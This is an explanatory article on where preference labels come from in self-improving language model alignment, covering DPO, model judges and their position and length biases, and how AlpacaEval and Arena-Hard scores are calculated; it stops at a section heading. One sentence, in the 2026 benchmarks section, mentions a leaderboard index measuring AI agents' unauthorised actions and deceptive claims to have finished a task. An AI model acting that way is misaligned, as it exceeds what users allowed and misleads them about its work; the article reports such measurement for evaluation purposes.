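# Who judges the answers: sources of preference labels in self-improving language model alignment

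## Preference pairs and where a judgement enters training

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it, a stage called alignment. Much of alignment uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the model, called the policy, more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one.

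Comparisons caught on partly because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The chosen answer is only better than the alternative beside it, as Lambert (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so both answers may be wrong.

For years, paid annotators made the comparisons. In self-improving alignment, the policy writes the candidate answers, and a labelling judge chooses between them without a new human label. The judge may be another model, the policy itself, or a one-line rule.

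### Why human labels became a bottleneck

The most obvious reason to use model labels instead of human ones is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs around half a million dollars, and the data arrives over several weeks. Labels also help most when they compare answers from the current family of models, so a policy that has changed needs new ones.

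Relying on human judgement may also limit how far a model can improve. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) observes that a reward model (a model trained on preference data to score answers) may be limited by the skill of the humans who labelled its data, and that it stays frozen while the policy improves. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that once a model matches its supervisors, their feedback may carry too little information to improve it. For ordinary chat, this argument is weaker than the one about price, since people can recognise an answer better than any they could write. It is stronger for hard reasoning and coding, where annotators often disagree, as Song (2026) notes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*.

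Lambert reports that companies still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models have little noise and a lot of bias. Random errors tend to cancel over thousands of pairs, but the policy learns a systematic bias.

Yang and colleagues require a self-improving loop to run without continuous human supervision and each cycle to build on the last. They allow outside teachers, reward models and automatic checkers. A policy that learns from a much stronger model's judgements therefore counts as self-improving, even though most of the information about quality comes from outside the policy.

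### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues provide a clear example. Their seed model, the policy before any preference training, was Llama 2 70B after ordinary fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. Each round then ran as follows.

1. A fixed model wrote new prompts, imitating eight examples.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differed.
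3. The labelling judge, here the policy itself, scored each answer from 0 to 5. It did so three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If the two scores were equal, the researchers discarded the pair.
5. Training on the pairs produced a new policy, which began the next round.

The first round of this kind supplied 3,964 pairs and the next 6,942. Most methods in this field keep the outline but change the third step. Song similarly divides the work into producing answers, evaluating them and turning the evaluations into a training signal. This separation matters when comparing judges, because a better result may have nothing to do with the judge unless the answers and the pairing rule stay the same.

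### What the loss keeps of a judgement

The training in step five is usually direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model first and then optimises the policy against it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that this recipe typically holds in memory at once. DPO needs the policy, one frozen reference model and the pairs. It minimises this loss:

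$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\bigl(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\bigr),\qquad \hat r_w=\beta\log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is an average over all $N$ pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before this training began. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the policy stays to the reference. The implicit reward of the chosen answer, $\hat r_w$, measures how much more probable that answer has become, on a log scale. The rejected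 answer's implicit reward, $\hat r_l$, is defined the same way, with $y_l$ in place of $y_w$.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket equals 1 and the loss falls to 0.31. If the judge had marked the other answer as chosen, the bracket would equal −1, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two log-probabilities in the opposite directions.

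The size of each update depends on a weight, $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, computed entirely from the policy and the reference model. The weight is large when the policy's ordering of the two answers contradicts the label.

The judge appears in the DPO formula only as the subscripts $w$ and $l$, so two judges that mark the same answers have the same effect on training. Scores of 5 and 1 produce the same kind of training example as scores of 4.1 and 4.0, and the example leaves out any written reasoning behind them. Lambert lists this equal treatment of pairs among DPO's weaknesses and describes variants that restore the margin, such as REBEL, which adds the difference between two reward-model scores. In plain DPO, the judge otherwise affects training only before the loss is computed, when its scores determine which two of several answers form the pair and which prompts are dropped as ties.

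Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what the loss aims at. If chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Training on preference pairs shifts the policy towards whatever is more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Random errors by the judge make the chosen and rejected answers more alike, which weakens the training signal, while a consistent bias makes the features it favours more common among chosen answers, so the policy learns them. In one set of experiments, better chosen answers reliably improved the policy, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference.

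### Whose answers the judge sees

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that DPO does not depend on how the answers were produced. Developers can sample them from the policy ("on-policy" answers) or take them from other models. This choice limits any judge, which can only choose among the answers it is given. Pan and colleagues state as a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good answer unchanged if that answer never appears in the comparisons. Real networks share weights across answers, however, so the probability of a missing answer can still change. Lambert describes DPO runs that lower the probability of both answers in a pair, perhaps in favour of text outside the dataset. The safer reading of the theorem is that nothing in the loss steers the policy towards the missing answer.

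Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared the two sources of answers using the same judge, a trained preference model called PairRM, to label both. They trained three models on ready-made answers from a public dataset and, separately, on the models' own answers. The scores are length-controlled win rates, meaning the percentage of test prompts on which a grading model prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's, adjusted for length.

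| Seed model | Before training | After one round on ready-made answers | After one round on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from ready-made ones, Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. But after a first round on ready-made answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more ready-made ones. Sun and colleagues infer two stages, an early one that needs variety and a later one that needs quality. Whether or not these stages are real, the table shows that the same judge can look useful or harmful depending on the seed model, which is a reason for caution when comparing papers.

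Developers have not settled whether the answers in a preference pair should come from the policy, the model being trained. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 project found in late 2024 that some of them should. In 2025 the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams took both answers from other models, on the theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than where they came from.

### One answer at a time, or two together

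A prompted judge is a general language model given written instructions to evaluate answers. A pointwise judge scores each answer alone, while a pairwise judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Four answers make six pairs, which take twelve calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, the same number as scoring each answer three times. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs and take 240 calls, compared with 48 calls to score each answer three times.

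Pairwise judging has its own fault, position bias, which is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each test question twice, then showed judges each pair of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer.

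Answer order still affects newer judges. On 1,120 pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts 76.2% of the time for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) forced four judges to choose between news summaries of equal length. Swapping the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the source article, so moving the article could turn a preference for the second summary into one for the first. The bias varies considerably by model. *BayesJudge* (2026) measured almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but counted 908 order-affected cases for Claude-Haiku-4.5,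 which picked the second answer in both orders in 794 of them.

Position bias is a particular problem in self-improvement. It is strongest when two answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and answers sampled from the same policy are often similar in quality.

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise, the pair is a tie. Zheng and colleagues proposed this for evaluation, and *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that developers have widely adopted it for training labels. It doubles the number of calls, and developers who drop the ties lose half their data if the judge reverses itself on half the pairs. Randomising the order takes fewer calls and turns the bias into noise. Zarei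 and colleagues cut order disagreement by 44 to 65% by letting the judge answer "equal" and making it reflect on each criterion separately.

A judge can pass the swap test perfectly without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer. Pointwise scoring does not fully avoid order effects either, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options or of the criteria in a grading rubric also changes the result.

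### Four sources of judgement and an invented example

Preference labels in self-improving alignment come from four kinds of source. The policy or an earlier copy of it can grade the policy's answers, either with written scores or through the implicit reward. A stronger outside model can grade them under written instructions, a practice that predates 2024. A reward model trained on earlier preference data can give each answer a numerical score. A simple rule, such as "the larger model's answer wins", can pick the winner without assessing the text.

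The example below, including its scores, is invented. The prompt is a question about how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the policy generates four answers.

| Answer | Words | Self-judge (0 to 5) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| B. "Lower a large egg, cold from the fridge, into boiling water for six and a half minutes. Then cool it in iced water, which stops the yolk from setting." | 29 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
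| C. "Soft-boiled eggs are a wonderful breakfast! Boil the egg for eleven minutes, then let it rest in the hot water for a while. Timing matters a great deal, so watch the clock carefully, and enjoy your perfect egg with toast." | 40 | 4.0 | −1.2 |
| D. "That depends on the egg." | 5 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

When the top answer is paired with the bottom one, the self-judge yields B over D and the reward model yields B over C. A "longest wins" rule yields C over D, which trains the policy towards a hard yolk. The self-judge missed the wrong cooking time in C and scored it 4.0, but this mistake is not visible in its training pair because C came neither first nor last. If the policy had written only B and C, the self-judge (4.3 against 4.0) and the reward model (2.1 against −1.2) would both have yielded B over C, while the length rule would have yielded C over B.

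## How win rates and length-controlled scores are calculated

The egg example shows that judges can build different pairs from the same answers. To find out which pairs are more useful, researchers train a policy on each set of pairs and test the policies. Much of this research uses AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model, the test judge, compares a policy's answers with a fixed set of baseline answers.

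### From verdicts to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, which its developers selected to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, wrote the baseline answers and is also the test judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation. For each prompt, the judge sees the baseline answer and the policy's answer in random order and gives a probability that the policy's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities, as a percentage.

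If the judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 that the policy's answer is better on three prompts, the win rate is their average, 56.7%. Counting each prompt as a win or a loss would make it 66.7%. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the policy and the baseline turns a score of 40% into 60%.

A win rate measures preference relative to one opponent, so the 805 answers from a policy at 40% could all be good or all be bad. The benchmark's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, warns that the prompts may not represent advanced use and that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. It advises against using the score for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

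### Why judges favour long answers

A model can easily raise its raw win rate by writing longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer "with as much detail as possible", its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

Human annotators also favor longer answers. According to the documentation in Ecosyste.ms, they chose the longer answer 64% of the time when two answers differed by more than 30 characters, compared with 68% for the judge in the first version of AlpacaEval and 79% for a judge using Llama 3 70B. Longer answers are sometimes better, so these figures only partly reflect length bias, a preference for length beyond what the content merits.

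Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate the two. They propose that the quality $Q$ a judge sees in an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has two parts:

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\propto\; D(y\mid x)+H(y\mid x).$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt). Information mass usually grows with length.

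The experiments varied either the desirability of an answer or the amount of information in it, while holding the other roughly steady. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote and judged the answers. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with loosely related detail also lost, as did biased and illogical ones. When only the requested amount of detail changed, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers then raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.16%.

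The pasting experiment is good evidence that the judge does not simply count words. The split is less certain, because asking for more detail may also make an answer more useful or accurate, and entropy cannot distinguish information the user wanted from information they did not. Still, if longer answers win partly because they carry more information, any correction for length may also remove some real quality.

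### The regression behind the length-controlled score

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability, to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{policy wins})=\sigma\Bigl(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Bigl(\frac{\text{len}(y_m)-\text{len}(y_b)}{s}\Bigr)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Bigr)$$

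The subscript $m$ stands for the policy under test and $b$ for the baseline, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is a single number for how much the judge favours the policy overall. (This $\theta$ has nothing to do with the network weights in the DPO loss.)

In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference across prompts. The function $\tanh$ maps any number to between −1 and 1, so the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this policy depend on length.

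The prompt term accounts for the baseline being stronger on some prompts than others. Each prompt has a difficulty, $\gamma_x$, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty affects this policy. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fitted the other coefficients for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore leaves the older scores unchanged.

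To get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average over the prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate}=100\times\frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\bigl(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\bigr)$$

Suppose that a regression gives an invented policy a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8, and that $s$ is 500 characters. Four of its prompts might look like this:

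| Length difference (characters) | Length term | Prompt term | Predicted win probability | With length term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +500 | 0.61 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| +1,000 | 0.77 | −0.3 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| −250 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

On the first prompt, the sum is −0.4 + 0.61 + 0.2 = 0.41, and $\sigma(0.41)$ is 0.60. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the probability falls to 0.45. Over the four prompts, the average drops from 46.5% to 40.2%. The probability rises on the fourth prompt because the policy gave the shorter answer there.

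The changes on the real leaderboard were often larger. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, against 2,049 for the baseline, and length control raised its win rate from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, an open model that submitted the best of 16 answers to each prompt, averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Length control therefore removed a raw gap of 19 points between the two models.

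### How well the correction works

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by giving several models the same instructions to be concise or detailed.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw: gap | LC: concise | LC: detailed | LC: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
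| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |

Length control almost removes the effect of asking Mixtral for concise or detailed answers, but it only shrinks the gap between the two from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the June 2023 GPT-4, and from 15.2 to 12.1 for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. Either way, a developer can gain several LC points by changing how much a policy writes.

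The main evidence for the LC score is its agreement with human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Dubois and colleagues ranked 38 models by raw win rate and by LC win rate, then compared each ranking with the Arena's using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.94 for raw win rates and 0.98 for LC win rates. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

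*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found a weaker correlation of 0.92 between LC win rates and the Arena ranking on 20 leading models. It fell to 0.88 when the ranking was based on votes on hard prompts and adjusted for style. Leading models are closer in strength, which probably makes them harder to rank. Policies that share a seed model and differ only in their preference labels are likely to be even closer, and neither correlation shows that AlpacaEval 2 can rank them.

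### Arena-Hard and style control

Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They sorted the prompts into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for expert knowledge. They kept 500 prompts, many of them technical.

The baseline is an earlier GPT-4 model, from March 2023. The test judge writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the policy's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, with a strong preference for one or the other at each end. It does this in both orders, which makes 1,000 verdicts per policy. The verdicts are turned into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths.

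The LC win rate corrects for length but not for other surface features, so a policy can keep any advantage it gains from using more bullet points, bold text or headings. Arena-Hard's optional style control adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. The model then estimates each policy's strength with these features held equal, much as the LC regression does for length.

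Li and colleagues tested style control on Llama 3.1 70B, which they told to write in different ways.

| Instruction | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the uncorrected score by nine points but lowered the corrected score by about two. Asking for heavy formatting barely changed the uncorrected score but lowered the style-controlled score by almost seven points. The formatting result is harder to interpret. The instruction may have made the content worse while the formatting made up for it in the uncorrected score, or the correction may subtract more than the formatting added.

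Neither correction accounts for features that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone or a style the judge shares with the policy. Changing the judge can also change the score substantially. In a comparison by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large had an LC win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself. Even so, the five models in the comparison kept the same order under all three judges.

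### When nearly every answer is longer

The regression learns the effect of length from variation within one policy's answers, so it needs some answers that are longer than the baseline's and some that are about as long or shorter. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check whether it is met. If a policy's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there is no data on how the judge treats its answers at the baseline's length, and the LC score is an extrapolation.

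The effects of the length and model terms are hard to tell apart when every answer is much longer than the baseline's. Suppose every answer is at least two standard deviations longer. The $\tanh$ then lies between 0.96 and 1 on every prompt, so the length term is nearly constant, like the model term. Leaving the prompt term aside, a model term of −0.4 with a length coefficient of 0.8 fits the verdicts about as well as a model term of 0.4 with a length coefficient of 0, but the LC win rate is 40% in the first case and 60% in the second.

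Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ to counter a trick in which a developer cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters so that the regression attributes the losses to shortness. Applied to GPT-4, the trick raised a raw win rate of 3.7% to an LC win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. For a policy whose answers are all long, the same penalty favours the fit with the smaller length coefficient, so the benefit of length stays in the score.

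D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected that this had happened in one of their experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The model's answers then grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its LC win rate rose by 6.99 points. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, its best checkpoint gained only 2.45 points. Another model they trained gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard but only 5.08 in LC win rate.

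This is suggestive at best. They did not check how many answers were longer than the baseline's. On a later version of MixEval-Hard, the suspect policy gained 5.05 points, close to the best result of 5.95. The policy had also learned to imitate the model family that serves as AlpacaEval's baseline and judge, which is another possible explanation.

Hu and colleagues avoid the extrapolation with a variant called AdapAlpaca. It holds baseline answers of several lengths and compares each of the policy's answers with one of similar length, so no regression is needed. When they tested Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, training still raised the win rate, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval. Because AdapAlpaca compares long answers only with long baseline answers, its score doesn't show whether a shorter answer would have been better.

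Researchers can at least report the raw win rate, the average response length, and the share of prompts on which the policy wrote more than the baseline. A large gap between the raw and LC scores is a reason to look more closely. For example, *SP2DPO* by He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B had a raw win rate of 16.65% and an LC win rate of 4.81% before any preference training, so the regression removed more than two thirds of its score.

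### How large a gap has to be

A win rate on 805 prompts is an estimate, and another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different number. If each verdict is simply a win or a loss, the standard error at a win rate of 40% is

$$100\times\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{805}}\approx 1.7\text{ points}.$$

The 95% confidence interval is about 3.4 points either way, from 36.6% to 43.4%. The documentation in Ecosyste.ms lists the same standard error, 1.7 points, for a model with a win rate of 41.2% on the first version of the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 averages probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses, so its standard error is somewhat smaller when the judge is often unsure. Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts, so the same formula gives a larger standard error of 2.2 points.

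Comparing two policies adds a second source of error. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points, and a gap would have to exceed 4.8 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. But both policies answer the same prompts and are compared against the same baseline, so their errors partly cancel. If the judge's verdicts on the two policies have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to 3.4 points, and at 0.8 it falls to 2.1.

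A gap of one point is therefore weak evidence that one set of labels was better than another. A gap of two points may be real, but confirming it requires comparing the two policies prompt by prompt. These thresholds also don't account for variation between training runs. Training again on the same labels with a different random seed would produce a slightly different policy, and the size of that difference can't be measured from a single run.

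Papers still report gaps of this size as improvements. He et al. tested a variant of DPO in which other language models decide how strongly each pair should count. It beat ordinary DPO by 1.07 LC points on Gemma-3-4B (42.15% against 41.08%) and by 0.10 points on Qwen3-4B. They used the LC win rate itself to select the best of at least nine versions of their method and the best of three ordinary DPO runs. If all these runs were equally good and their errors independent, the best of nine would beat the best of three by about 1.1 points on average. The runs share prompts, so the actual advantage from choosing among more runs is smaller, but it still favours the new method. On two other models, the new method scored 0.61 and 1.34 points lower than ordinary DPO, and those gaps are no more conclusive.

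### The benchmarks in 2026

According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the latest official AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard dates from 27 December 2024 and includes none of the frontier models released in 2026. Researchers still use the benchmark, and He and colleagues ran its official pipeline with the default judge. The *alpaca_eval* documentation for the EvalScope evaluation toolkit lists the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. EvalScope does not support the length-controlled (LC) win rate, so its scores are not comparable with most published ones.

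Arena-Hard has changed more. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto* describes version 2.0, which has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as test judges. Version 2.0 scores can't be compared with scores from 2024 because both the prompts and the judges are different.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still ranks leading models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models on most days in early October 2026, on separate leaderboards for text, images, web development and agents. On 8 October it added an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. These leaderboards are of little help to a researcher who wants to compare several versions of a small policy on the same day, and AlpacaEval is still used for that.

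Keeping the old judge and baseline allows a result from 2026 to be compared with one from 2024, but small models have caught up with the baseline on these prompts. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from an LC win rate of 22.9% to 51.7%. In the experiments by He and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B had a raw win rate of 55% before they trained it. Neither model is likely to be better than GPT-4 Turbo in general. The judge is also older than some of the models that help to prepare the training data, which in the same experiments included GPT-5-mini. If a newer labelling judge trains a policy to avoid errors that GPT-4 Turbo cannot detect, the win rate may not change.

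## The model grades its own answers

The policy itself is the cheapest judge, because developers need no second model. Since the judge and the policy share weights, the judge may also improve as the policy does. But if the policy tends to write answers with a particular flaw, it will probably favor that flaw when judging too, and training will then reinforce it.

### The five-point prompt

Yuan and colleagues introduced the best-known version of self-judging in January 2024. The prompt with which their Llama 2 70B policy graded its own answers contains one question and one answer, and tells the model to add a point for each of these:

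1. The answer is relevant and gives some information.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It fits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. None of the points directly depends on whether the answer is true. The second and fourth points reward coverage, which usually takes more words.

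The model's agreement with human rankings depends heavily on the wording of this prompt. Yuan and colleagues also tried an older prompt that describes five levels of quality and has the model pick one. With the same model and the same answers, the share of pairs that the model and the humans put in the same order was 65.1% for the additive prompt and 26.6% for the older one. Guessing would give 50%. Tied scores may explain part of the shortfall, but the older prompt's scores also correlated negatively with the human rankings (−0.18, against 0.25 for the additive prompt). Yuan and colleagues think the model could not easily break a multiple-choice question into separate aspects of quality.

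### Where human judgement enters

Before the first round, the model also trained on 1,630 examples of grading from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt. The dataset has no written justifications, so Yuan and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama 2 grade the answers and kept the gradings that ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some of the gradings that gave a 4, because that score was so common.

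Training on the grading examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. In a run without them, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly every answer a 4. Tied answers produce no pair, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 with the examples. The policy still improved, but it fell far behind the one trained on the examples. Self-rewarding needs no new human labels in each round, but this model relied on existing ones to get started.

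### What two rounds achieved

| | Seed model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 raw win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gain, and length-controlled scores did not exist yet. The effect could be large, since asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate by 14 points without any training. The small decline in maths suggests that the policy did not become more capable in general. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mostly helps a model use what it already knows.

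Three of the authors also compared the policies' answers with those of an ordinary fine-tuned model. They judged pairs of answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided. The policy's advantage grew with each round. This is useful support, but with 50 prompts a win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and human judges also tend to favour longer answers.

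The paper claims that the judge improved along with the policy, gaining 3.0 points in agreement without further grading examples. The test set had 541 answers, covering about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs, so each agreement figure has a standard error of nearly two points. The improvement may be real, but it is small next to the 13.6-point gain from the grading examples and the 38.5-point difference between the two prompts.

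Another experiment shows that the judge's low scores matter too. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers that had received a perfect 5, without any rejected answers. The resulting model was no better than the ordinary fine-tuned model, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on human preference data both to write the chosen answers and to pick the better of two answers. A frozen copy of this model then labelled new pairs of answers as the policy wrote them. The copy matched the human choice on 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 66.1% for a separate reward model. Without the writing task, its accuracy was 66.5%, so learning to write good answers may help slightly with recognising them. Because the judge is frozen, it neither improves nor deteriorates during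 training.

### Judging the judgements

Yuan and colleagues trained their model as a judge only once, before the first round. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (July 2024), researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, tried to keep training the judge. They used a single model that writes answers as the actor, scores them as the judge, and, as the meta-judge, decides which of two written judgements is more accurate.

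The researchers first fine-tuned the seed model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the grading examples from Yuan and colleagues. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the answer whose scores varied most, using that variation as a measure of the judge's uncertainty. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer in pairs, once in each order. The judgement with the best record was labelled chosen, and the one with the worst record was labelled rejected.

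DPO then trained the model on pairs of judgements as well as pairs of answers, so the judge's written reasoning affects the loss, which it doesn't in the usual setup.

The researchers corrected for position bias by giving less weight to wins from the favoured position. If the judgement shown first wins 60 of 100 comparisons, a win from the first position counts as 0.4 and a win from the second counts as 0.6.

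### The length-control rule

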